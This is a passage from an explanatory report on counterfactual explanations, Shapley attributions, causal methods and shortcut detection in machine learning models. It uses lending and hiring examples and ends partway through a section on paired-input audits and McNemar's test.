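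d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, one takes each record's distance from the median value and finds the median of those distances. A change of £5,000 in income therefore counts for less where incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

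Suppose an applicant to our lender scores 47 and the cut-off is 50. Each extra £1,000 of income adds half a point, so £6,000 more would be enough. If the MAD of income is £10,000, that change has a distance of 0.6. An address outside the district would also add 3 points, but its distance is less clear. When more than half of the records share the same value of a yes-or-no feature, its MAD is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the lender has to choose a distance itself. With the same model, the explanation includes only income if the lender counts a change of district as 1, but only address if it counts the change as 0.5.

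Wachter and colleagues found related problems with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages such as 8.4 and −1.6. The MAD-weighted distance gave sensible answers. For example, a black student with an exam score of 28 would have received an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5.

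The explanations for white students changed only the exam score, so no white student could have learned from their own explanation that race affected the network's output. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an explanation that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that does not change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

They chose not to use a causal model of the world. Their definition adapts an idea from the theory of knowledge, that a person would not believe p if q were false. For example, someone might trust a new acquaintance for being a Capricorn, but would not have done so if the acquaintance had been born in another month. This can be true of the believer whether or not star signs affect character. Similarly, one can establish what a model's output depends on without knowing the causal relations among the things the model describes.

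Wachter and colleagues give two main reasons for this choice. People can use the explanations to check their records for mistakes, and one entry can be wrong without others being wrong. Accurate causal models are also difficult to build and to explain to the public. The first reason is a good one when the bank has recorded a person's income wrongly, since correcting the figure changes only that input. But Wachter and colleagues also want to help people get a better decision in future, and the first reason does not cover that aim. A person who earns more may also save more and borrow less, and the model will score the whole new record.

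### Real causes of the output, but not all of them

By Woodward's definition, an input is a cause of the output if changing it alone can change the output. If a counterfactual explanation correctly states that changing only income would turn a refusal into an approval, then income is a cause of the refusal. If the explanation changes income and debt together, we can treat the pair as a single variable that passes the same test, so income and debt are each part of a cause. A correct counterfactual explanation therefore identifies at least one cause of the model's output.

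An exact search for the closest counterfactual would not change features that have no effect on the model's output, since undoing an unnecessary change brings the new input closer to the original. A search that stops too early might still change them along with the others.

There is no similar guarantee that an explanation identifies all the causes. In the lender's example, a higher income or a different address would each have been enough for approval, but the applicant hears only about the nearer change. A dishonest lender could exploit this by choosing a distance measure that always places a change of race further away than any other change. Many methods also leave out changes that people cannot make, such as becoming younger. This restriction is well meant, but an applicant refused because of their age would never find out.

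A complete account would list every input that can change the decision alone and every group of inputs that can change it jointly. Six inputs form 63 groups, counting single inputs, and twenty form more than a million. Each group also has many combinations of values. It is unclear whether testing them all is feasible for large models.

The complete list would also be poor advice, because some causes change the output only at extreme values. Debt might be a cause because the model would have approved the applicant if they had no debt, which is little help to someone who owes £200,000. To serve both purposes, a lender would need to give a full list of causes to people who want to challenge a decision and a short list of feasible changes to people who want to apply again, though both lists would describe only the model.

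### Equations and mathematical objects

Even a complete list of causes does not show how the output depends on them. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) give the example of Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000. A bank's model turns him down, and the explanation is that it would have approved him at $35,000. This is consistent with a model in which income makes no difference until it reaches exactly $35,000, and with one in which $34,000 would be enough if Mr Jones enrolled on an MBA. The explanation therefore does not show how much each cause matters or how the causes interact.

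White and d'Avila Garcez draw on Woodward's account of scientific explanation, which requires a general relationship as well as particular counterfactuals. They argue that an explanation of a model's output should include an equation that is at least approximately true for cases near the one being explained. They point out that physicists would look for the governing equation and would not be satisfied with a few instances.

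Their own method, CLEAR, creates artificial inputs similar to the case, runs them through the model and fits a regression to the outputs. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000 a year. Changing the record to "married" raised the network's output to 0.57. CLEAR's regression predicted 0.61, and the method reports this error of 0.04 to the user.

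Wachter and colleagues had already shown that simple approximations of this kind can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when there is only one variable, and they doubted that the public could understand the approximations' limitations. Reporting the error answers part of their objection. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank customer, who may want to know only which features mattered most.

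The case for using an equation to understand a model seems strong, although an applicant checking a payslip may need only the one figure. But the equation can't help decide whether a dependence is spurious, because CLEAR fits its regression to the network's outputs. The equation would be the same whether marriage raises earnings, high earners are more likely to marry, or marriage and high earnings both become more common with age.

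In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman questions whether a model's inputs cause its output at all. Training fits a function to data, and a function is an abstract object. A computer that runs the model goes through a causal process, but the computer is not the model. If the hardware malfunctions, the computer may display the wrong result, but the function still has the same value for that input. On this view, an explanation of a model's output resembles an explanation in mathematics.

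Buijsman keeps the idea that outputs depend counterfactually on inputs, and argues that changes to a model's inputs meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention once the word "cause" is removed from them. But mathematical dependence can run in both directions. If the model would have approved Mr Jones at $35,000, we can also reason that if it had approved him, his recorded income would have been $35,000. Given a measure of distance between inputs, searches like the one by Wachter and colleagues calculate this income from the approval. Yet we explain the refusal by the income, not the other way around. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model has to process the input before it can produce the output, and that this order gives the explanation its direction.

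The dispute makes little practical difference to an applicant, because both sides agree on which changes to the input would change the output. The definition of spurious dependence also works whichever side is right, because all it requires of the model is counterfactual dependence.

### Why a difference-maker makes a difference

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that naming a difference-maker often fails to give people what they want from an explanation. Suppose a bank turns down a mortgage application and explains that the applicant's lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. The applicant might reasonably ask why loan history matters. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing or just correlate with affluence, and the same counterfactual about the model is true in either case. Taylor considers the second basis arguably less fair and more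 likely to entrench inequality.

The model's dependence on loan history could be spurious under both of Taylor's possibilities, with loan history a proxy for careful habits in one and for wealth in the other. Even if loan history is a sign of responsible borrowing, adding an old loan to a careless person's file would not make that person careful. Evidence about borrowers could help distinguish the two possibilities. If wealth alone accounts for the correlation, loan history should not predict repayment among equally wealthy borrowers. Checking this requires good data on wealth, which no explanation of the model provides.

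Taylor concludes that people often want a reason, meaning a justification for giving weight to a factor, and doubts that it makes sense to ask an automated system for one. The company that uses the system may have reasons but often keeps them private. Difference-makers can also be hard to extract from complex systems. Explaining every automated decision in the detail people need would require far more openness than anyone has demanded of bank managers.

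Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, that is enough to justify a response, whatever produced the decisions. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which is based on what women face rather than on what misogynists think. She acknowledges that it is unclear how well information about outcomes would protect people's autonomy.

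Judging a program by its outcomes avoids having to attribute reasons to it, but does not test for spurious dependence. A lender could favour the rich while relying only on genuine causes of repayment, or refuse rich and poor applicants at the same rate while relying on an irrelevant feature.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, object that Taylor's proposal leaves out the agency of individuals. A person whom a bank has wrongly turned down wants that decision reversed, and statistics about the bank's customers may not help. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person has information they can use as a basis for demanding that it be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, not prove one, so that somebody should review the decision.

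They test counterfactual explanations against this standard with several examples. One, taken from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. Employers used software with personality tests to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs, and a lawsuit alleged that this led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions. The relevant counterfactual is that Behm would have been offered an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. If this were false, it would be hard to see how he had a case.

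Even if the counterfactual is true, Behm also has to show that his disorder caused the low score and that the disorder did not matter, or mattered too little, for the job. The counterfactual is about the software, but these two claims are about what affects test scores and job performance in the world. According to Huang and Grote, Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his condition did not impair his performance. Another applicant could receive the same explanation and have no such reports.

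In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron can cause anaemia and fatigue, so diet is a sensible predictor in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Huang and Grote argue that he can use the explanation to show that the pattern behind the prediction does not apply to him. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has reason to think he is among the 5% it gets wrong.

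The model's dependence on diet need not be spurious here, because changing people's diets could change how many of them become fatigued. The problem is that an effect in the population may be absent in one person. Thalassaemia also often causes anaemia and fatigue by itself, which Huang and Grote do not discuss. Yaojun might therefore be right that the explanation does not fit him, while the prediction that he is at high risk is still correct.

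Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactual explanations as companies now provide them. A company can choose the explanation that suits it, and applicants may not know which one they need. A candidate might learn that being white or being a man would not have been enough on its own to get an interview, but being both would have been. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of suspect features.

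They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from case workers who know the law and the subject. The limit is needed because unrestricted questions could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model. They leave open how much cost would be acceptable. The proposal would help when explanations are incomplete, since an applicant who suspected that address mattered could ask about it directly. But questioning the software, however often, would not have produced the job reports that Behm needed.

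Some of these questions also have a clearer meaning for the program than for the world. One can check whether the model would have invited a candidate if they were white by changing an input and rerunning it. It is much less clear what it would mean for the same person to have been white in real life, or whether their school, neighbourhood and income should stay the same, and the model's answer does not settle this. Huang and Grote note that such counterfactuals raise difficult technical, metaphysical and legal questions.

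### From the model to its subject

Yaojun can judge the explanation only because he knows how diet and thalassaemia affect iron. The philosopher Emily Sullivan made a more general argument of this kind in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. She compares a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions with one that supposedly recognises sexual orientation from faces. Both are opaque, but medical research had already linked the appearance of moles to melanoma, while no comparable evidence supported the second network.

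In lending, this means the explanation "debt lowered the score" can help us understand defaults if other research shows that debt affects repayment. That research then provides most of the support for the causal conclusion. Without it, the explanation can still suggest a hypothesis to test.

In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (2022), David Watson observes that explanation methods are often ambiguous about whether their explanations should be faithful to the model or to the system it represents. In the example by Janzing and colleagues, one method gave credit to an input that the model did not use. This was wrong about the model but reasonable as a description of the data, since that input always agreed with the one the model used.

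Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2024) developed this second use in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. A well-fitted model approximates some property of the data's distribution, such as the average outcome among people with given features. Researchers can therefore use suitable summaries of the model as estimates of the population and calculate how uncertain those estimates are. The lender could legitimately learn this way that people from a district default more often than others with the same income and debts.

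Even a perfect summary of a model can be identical in two worlds with different causal relationships, as in the income and phone example. The lender would therefore need causal assumptions from outside the model to conclude that living in the district causes defaults.

### What readers infer

People may draw unjustified causal conclusions from an explanation. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, using two online experiments with a total of 364 native English speakers in the UK or Ireland.

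In the first experiment, 93 participants imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree; some seemed irrelevant, such as owning an office plant; and others were more likely to be effects of high pay, such as renting a penthouse. Tešić and Hahn invented the list rather than taking it from a real model.

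Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. A prediction group of 31 learned that an AI system used the factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. An explanation group of 32 also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected people with that feature to earn more, and how confident they were. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom adopt the feature to raise his salary. Tešić and Hahn used this last rating to measure causal belief, because renting a penthouse may be a good sign of high pay even though it is a poor way to get a rise.

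The explanation group made stronger recommendations than either of the other groups (both p < 0.001), while the prediction and control groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.74). The effect was significant for seven of the factors taken together, but not for education and employment sector (p = 0.12), which participants already regarded as worth changing.

The explanations may have convinced readers that the factors were better predictors. Tešić and Hahn reject this because the explanation and prediction groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they expected people with each feature to earn more (p = 0.36). That is some evidence against it, but a small sample can miss a real difference. The explanation group also knew that each factor counted in Tom's favour and could change the prediction alone, whereas the prediction group knew only that the system used it. A further group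 that received this information without the "if Tom had" wording would show how much of the effect comes from the counterfactual form.

Tešić and Hahn report a small effect (η² = 0.03), which means that a participant's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in the answers. This figure also suggests that their test treated each person's nine ratings as independent. For recommendations, the test statistic was 27, which the standard formula converts to an η² of 0.03 if all 837 ratings count as separate observations, but 0.28 if each person counts once. One person's ratings are likely to resemble each other, so if the test did treat them as independent, the p-values are too small.

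The second experiment repeated the first with 271 new participants and added a warning. Half of the six groups, which had 44 to 46 people each, saw the warning before they started and again before the questions. For participants who read explanations, the warning said that AI systems learn correlations, that a correlated factor need not cause higher pay, and that the explanations described these correlations, not actual causes.

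Again, among people who saw no warning, those who read explanations made stronger recommendations than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.02). This time, people who saw only the prediction also made stronger recommendations than the control group. The six groups accounted for about 2.6% of the variation, using the same formula as before and counting every rating separately.

The warning weakened the recommendations of people who read explanations (p = 0.01), leaving them not significantly different from those of people who saw only the prediction. It had no significant effect on people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.39). People who read both the explanations and the warning still made stronger recommendations than either control group (p ≤ 0.002). The warning therefore seems to have counteracted the effect of the explanations, but not the effect of learning that an AI system used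 the factor.

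## Experiments on data whose causal structure is known

We rarely know which features of a real loan affect repayment, so it is hard to tell whether a model's dependence on a feature is spurious, or whether a test for spurious dependence gives the right answer. Many researchers therefore build or alter the data themselves. They decide what causes the target, add a feature that is correlated with the target but does not affect it, and train a model. They can then change the added feature to see whether the model's output changes, and check whether an explanation or test would have revealed the dependence to somebody who did not know about it.

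### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) builds a simple and widely used example from black-and-white images of handwritten digits. It labels the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then switches a random quarter of the labels, so the shape of the digit predicts the final label 75% of the time. It also colours each image red or green according to its final label, but swaps the colour for 20% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test environment it swaps the colour for 90% of the images, which reverses the correlation. Because the colour is assigned from the label, repainting an image would not change its label.

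Across the two training environments, colour predicts the label about 85% of the time. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is more often right, so the best general rule for the training data ignores shape altogether. The network with ordinary training came close to following this rule:

| Network | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
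| Ordinary training, coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimization, coloured images | 70.8% | 66.9% |

A classifier that used only colour would get 10% of the test images right. The method in the last row discourages the network from using features whose relationship with the label differs between environments. This removed most of the dependence on colour.

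The test environment exposed the network's reliance on colour because its colours were reversed. On new images from the training environments, this network would probably have scored higher than the greyscale one. Repainting a few images would also have exposed the reliance, but someone would have had to think of testing colour first.

In a simulation, researchers can intervene on the world as well as on the model. Pichler and Hartig also tested their lung cancer models on a simulated randomised trial, where the models that used lung volume did worse than those restricted to smoking and diet. Choosing those two features required knowing the causal graph, which a lender usually does not know.

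### Two ways to fill in missing features

Shapley values give every feature a share of the credit for an output, so they might reveal a dependence that nobody had thought to check. But the shares depend on how the calculation fills in features it treats as unknown. In the earlier example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, a feature the model ignored received half the credit because it always agreed with the one the model used. A weaker correlation can also produce misleading shares.

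Suppose a lender's score depends only on income. The average score is 60, and each standard deviation of income above or below the average adds or subtracts 10 points. The wealth of an applicant's district has a correlation of 0.8 with income, but the model ignores it. One applicant's income is one standard deviation below average and the district's wealth is two below, so the score is 50. Shapley values divide the shortfall of 10 points between the two features, using the expected score when only some of the features are known:

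| Known features | Expected score, missing features filled in independently | Expected score, missing features filled in from correlated data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Income | 50 | 50 |
| District | 60 | 44 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. Independent filling draws incomes from all applicants, so the expected score stays at 60. The other method draws incomes from people in similarly poor districts. If both features are normally distributed, these people's average income is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations below the overall mean, which gives an expected score of 44.

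The calculation then adds the features in each possible order. With correlated filling, adding the district first changes the expected score by −16. Adding income next changes it by +6, because the applicant earns more than most people in such a district. In the other order, income contributes −10 and the district contributes 0. The averages are −8 for the district and −2 for income, so the calculation attributes most of the low score to the district, which did not affect it. With independent filling, income contributes −10 and the district contributes 0 in both orders.

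Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe this as the choice in their title, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and argue that it should depend on the purpose. For a linear model, independent filling gives feature i a credit of βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is the person's value and μᵢ is the average value. A feature with a weight of zero therefore gets no credit.

Chen and colleagues showed the difference on health survey data from 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. It did not use body mass index, but correlated filling still gave that feature some credit. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could show when a model indirectly uses a sensitive feature that its developers removed, though they note that simpler analyses of correlation can do so too.

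For loans, they recommend being true to the model. They trained a model to predict default using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time in rank order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent filling. The experiment measured only changes in the model's predictions, so it does not show that changing these features would have made anyone more likely to repay.

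Chen and colleagues' example for being true to the data used real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a lasso, a regression method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes with correlated filling recovered more of the true causes, probably because the lasso sometimes dropped a cause and kept a correlated gene, and spreading the credit between them brought the cause back into the ranking. But this also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect.

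Both methods have technical problems too. Independent filling can feed the model combinations of features that rarely occur. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that correlated filling is highly sensitive to sparse data and can give counterintuitive results. The dispute continues. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland disagree with Janzing and colleagues and prefer correlated filling in risk management. A compromise uses independent filling but only with realistic combinations.

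Independent filling seems better for finding out whether a model uses a feature. But neither version can show whether the dependence is spurious, because both use only the model and the distribution of its inputs, and these are the same in both income and phone price worlds.

### Adding a causal graph

Some methods add information about how the inputs affect one another. *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) describes a video channel that copies everything from another channel. The two features are identical in the data, but if we know which channel is copying, it makes more sense to give the original all the credit for predicted revenue than to split the credit equally. The paper's measure does this because it is based on how much the output varies when a feature's own source of variation is replaced, and a perfect copy has no such source. The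 original would get full credit even if the model used only the copy, so this credit does not show which input the model uses.

Causal dependence plots, which Loftus, Bynum and Hansen presented at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, show how a trained model's output changes when a feature changes along with whatever it affects. An ordinary partial dependence plot varies one input in each person's record, leaves the other inputs alone, and averages the outputs. For a causal dependence plot, the user supplies a causal model of the inputs. For each value of the feature, the method simulates how each person's other inputs would change, runs the trained model on the new records, and averages the outputs.

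In one example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise

If P rises from 0.5 to 1 and F stays fixed, S falls by 0.75. If F responds to the change in P, F rises by 1.75 and S rises by 1. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from these equations. The ordinary plot showed the predicted salary rising weakly with parental income, even though the true direct effect is negative, so the forest had not learned the direct effect correctly. The causal plot showed a stronger rise, closer to the true total effect.

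The two kinds of plot can slope in opposite directions even when both describe the model correctly. Loftus and colleagues used data on proteins in human cells and a published causal graph to study how a neural network's prediction for one protein depended on another. As the second protein increased, the prediction fell if the other inputs were held fixed and rose if they were allowed to respond to the change.

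The method depends on the causal model that the user supplies, and a wrong one can produce a misleading plot. The causal model only has to cover the chosen feature and whatever that feature affects. A user who is unsure of it can plot the results from several candidates. In the 2023 version of the work, Loftus and colleagues tried learning the causal graph from breast cancer data, but the algorithm could not determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape.

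A lender could use such a plot to estimate how applicants' scores would respond if they moved house and their earnings changed as a result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's explanations leave out such indirect changes. But the causal model need not include the target, in this case repayment, and a plot of scores does not show whether repayment would change. In one of the 2023 simulations, the plots accurately showed a linear model's predictions following a cubic curve, while the real outcome followed a different curve.

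In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (released in 2020, published in 2025), Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser learn a graph that includes the model's output. Their method is meant for models whose raw inputs mean little individually, such as the pixels of a photograph. The analyst records features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing, together with the model's output for each image. An algorithm called FCI first draws a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if a statistical test finds the pair independent, either outright or when certain other variables are held fixed. The pattern of the remaining lines then helps determine the direction of the arrows.

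A one-way arrow from a feature to the output means that the feature influences the output. A two-headed arrow means that the two are associated only because something unrecorded influences both. When the data cannot distinguish these cases, the graph marks the feature as a possible cause. Sani and colleagues argue that causal dependence plots and causal versions of Shapley values can give wrong results when the analyst has left out an important feature, whereas their method allows for such omissions.

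They tested it on simulated images of bars, circles and triangles, using a classifier whose output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars. In images without a circle, a horizontal bar raised the chance of a triangle from 12% to 55%, so triangles were correlated with the output. They then left horizontal bars off the algorithm's list of features. The algorithm correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and found that triangles were associated with the output only through something missing from the list.

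In photographs of birds, the algorithm most consistently marked wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. In chest X-rays, it most consistently marked three findings that doctors associate with pneumonia, including fluid around the lungs. These results are plausible, but nobody knew the right answers in advance. The X-ray dataset also had only 240 images, and the classifier was right on about 75% of the test images.

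The method assumes that independence in the data reflects a missing causal arrow rather than two effects that happen to cancel. It also requires features that people can name and that do not determine one another exactly. The method may identify no definite causes when the data cannot rule out hidden common causes.

Sani and colleagues call a feature "spurious" if it is only associated with the output, as the triangles are. This is almost the opposite of the meaning used here, which requires the output to depend on the feature. They also assume that the true label affects the features and never the reverse. For example, pneumonia can cause fluid around the lungs, but draining the fluid would not remove the infection. Under this assumption, every dependence the method finds is spurious in this report's sense, including those a doctor would consider reasonable. A lender could use the method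 to learn which features influence scores, but would need other evidence about which ones affect repayment.

### Features that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find a spurious feature they do not already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and in each dataset they added one of three signals to the images of a single class: a small text tag, a striped pattern, or a blurred background. For example, the hand X-rays of children before puberty might all carry a hospital's tag.

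To check whether a model had learned the signal, the researchers added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. A model counted as flawed if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the signal. It counted as sound if fewer than 10% moved for every class and signal.

The first experiments studied four attribution methods, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to a model's output. For a flawed model that relies on a tag in the image, an ideal explanation would highlight only the tag. On hand X-rays, the actual explanations of flawed models had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to this ideal, where 1 means identical. But explanations of sound models on tagged images also scored 0.46 to 0.61. The methods therefore often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it.

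A user who knows nothing about the tag may look only at images without one. On such images, explanations of flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations do not reveal an unknown signal. By their own scale, however, the lower figures mean the two sets looked quite different. This would help only a user who had a sound model to compare with and could work out what the difference meant.

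Another method, TCAV, measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user defines in advance. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and was less prone to false alarms than the attribution methods. Neither kind of method reliably detected the blur, even when the user knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some learned of possible spurious signals in advance and others did not. The table gives the median answers:

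| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were not warned, those who saw explanations were less willing to recommend the flawed model than those who saw none, but their median answer was neutral. Only people who were both warned and shown TCAV explanations tended to reject the model.

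*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may work even when the signal is unknown. It proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Newer methods try to find the suspicious features on their own. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned to use four of them. The method clearly identified three of those four but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a "continuous sound". It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut, though five correlations are too few to give a reliable error rate.

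*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches a trained image network for concepts that behave differently depending on which kind of mistake training would correct. Suppressing these concepts substantially improved accuracy for the worst-served groups in two standard image datasets.

With text, researchers often study correlations already in the data instead of planting them. In one dataset of sentence pairs, where a classifier must judge whether one sentence contradicts the other, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher when the word "never" appears. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this correlation does not show whether a classifier relies on the word.

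Their method first has a language model propose surface patterns, each written as short code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the edit. If removing the pattern makes the classifier less confident in the label it predicts, the method counts the classifier as relying on that pattern.

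On the sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed 9 of 10 candidate patterns for BERT, a language model from 2018, but only 6 for the similar model RoBERTa. The patterns included known shortcuts, such as treating negative words as signs of contradiction. On a task of classifying text as positive or negative, they found patterns in the data but none that the classifier used. So a correlation in the training data is a poor guide to what a particular model has learned.

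If a text contains several patterns, the method by default tries to remove them all at once, so the effect of one pattern might count as evidence for another. The result also depends on the second language model detecting when an edit has changed the meaning. Changing a word cleanly is harder than changing the colour of a digit.

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) used explanations to choose which parts of a text to change, and found that models relied too much on names and topical keywords. *SWEET* (2026) studied five language models that write out their reasoning before answering. It added irrelevant information to mathematics problems, where such information clearly cannot affect the right answer. Changing the models' weights improved average accuracy and narrowed the accuracy gap between the original and altered problems, but made some models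 worse on some sets of problems. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they do not show whether irrelevant details in a loan application would mislead the same models.

### Training on edited examples

Edited examples can also help remove a dependence. Kaushik and colleagues had people rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and negative reviews as positive ones, changing only what was needed to reverse the sentiment. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews had given large weights to irrelevant words such as "will", "my" and "script". They also treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romance" as a sign of a positive one.

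Suppose 70 of 100 horror reviews are negative. Editing them produces 100 more reviews that still contain the word "horror", but 70 of these are positive. In the combined data, the word appears equally often with each label, so it no longer predicts the label by itself. Classifiers trained on the combined data gave little weight to such words. They also did better on tweets and on reviews from Amazon and Yelp.

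Kaushik and colleagues replaced different parts of the training texts with random words to test whether people had correctly identified the words that determine the label. The classifier trained on the original reviews was 87.8% accurate on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp. Replacing the passages people had identified as relevant reduced accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp. Replacing everything else reduced it by about 10% on film reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp, which fits the idea that the other words had been misleading.

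The pattern was weaker when the task was to judge how two sentences relate. Replacing the less relevant words reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy by 6.2% on data like its training data and by 2.3% to 5.5% on other datasets. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, classifiers trained on human edits were 1.9% to 21.5% more accurate than classifiers trained on reviews rewritten by software.

Editing reviews could teach a classifier to ignore useful evidence along with the irrelevant words. Any word the editor did not need to change stays in both versions of a review, so it becomes balanced between the labels even if it is real evidence of the writer's opinion. Editors might also introduce new patterns, for example by making most reviews negative with the same few words.

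The approach is harder to apply to loans. A reader can tell which words make a review positive, but a lender would need to know what affects repayment to edit a defaulter's file into that of someone who would have repaid. The lender could still change an address and keep the original outcome, which would teach the model to ignore addresses, but that is only appropriate if the lender already knows that address has no effect on repayment.

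### How common the problem is

Experiments with planted features cannot show how often real systems depend on non-causes. Researchers choose how strongly a planted feature predicts the target, and often make it easy to learn. In the coloured digits, colour predicted the label better than shape did. Adebayo and colleagues studied only models that clearly relied on the planted signal or clearly did not, while a lender's model may rely slightly on each of many non-causal features.

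*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes spurious correlations as common across popular datasets. Those are research datasets, and researchers made some of them, like the coloured digits, to study the problem. The results for BERT and RoBERTa show that two similar models can use different correlations from the same data.

The reliability of a test's positive results depends on how common spurious features are. Suppose a test detects 75% of spurious dependencies and wrongly flags 5% of the other features. If half of the features it checks are spurious, about 94% of its flags will be correct. If only 1 in 100 is spurious, about 13% of its flags will be correct. Experiments with planted features can estimate the test's two error rates, but the proportion of spurious features has to be measured in real systems.

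## Paired-input audits of hiring and lending models

Companies can now use language models to screen job and loan applicants. Nobody planted known features in these models, so researchers have to change the applications to find out what affects the decisions. In a paired-input audit, the auditor makes two versions of an application that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's name, runs the model on both, and compares the outputs. Economists had already tested employers in a similar way. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with Black-sounding or white-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. Unlike an employer, a model can evaluate both versions of a résumé without the first affecting its evaluation of the second.

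A general-purpose language model is trained on text rather than loan records, so repayment is not strictly its target. But a lender that uses one wants the model's decisions to match whether applicants would repay, so we can still ask whether those decisions depend on something that has no effect on repayment.

### Scoring an audit

Suppose an auditor writes a formal and a casual version of each of 2,500 loan applications. The model gives both versions the same decision in 2,260 pairs. In 150 pairs it approves only the formal version, and in 90 it approves only the casual one. The gap in approval rates is (150 − 90)/2,500, or 2.4 percentage points.

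Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different decisions on different runs. Some of the 240 flips would therefore have happened without any change in tone. But random flips should go in each direction equally often. McNemar's test checks this by comparing the two counts, b and c:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 240 = 15

If tone made no difference, a value this large would occur in about 1 audit in 10,000. The formula excludes pairs with matching decisions because they favour neither version.

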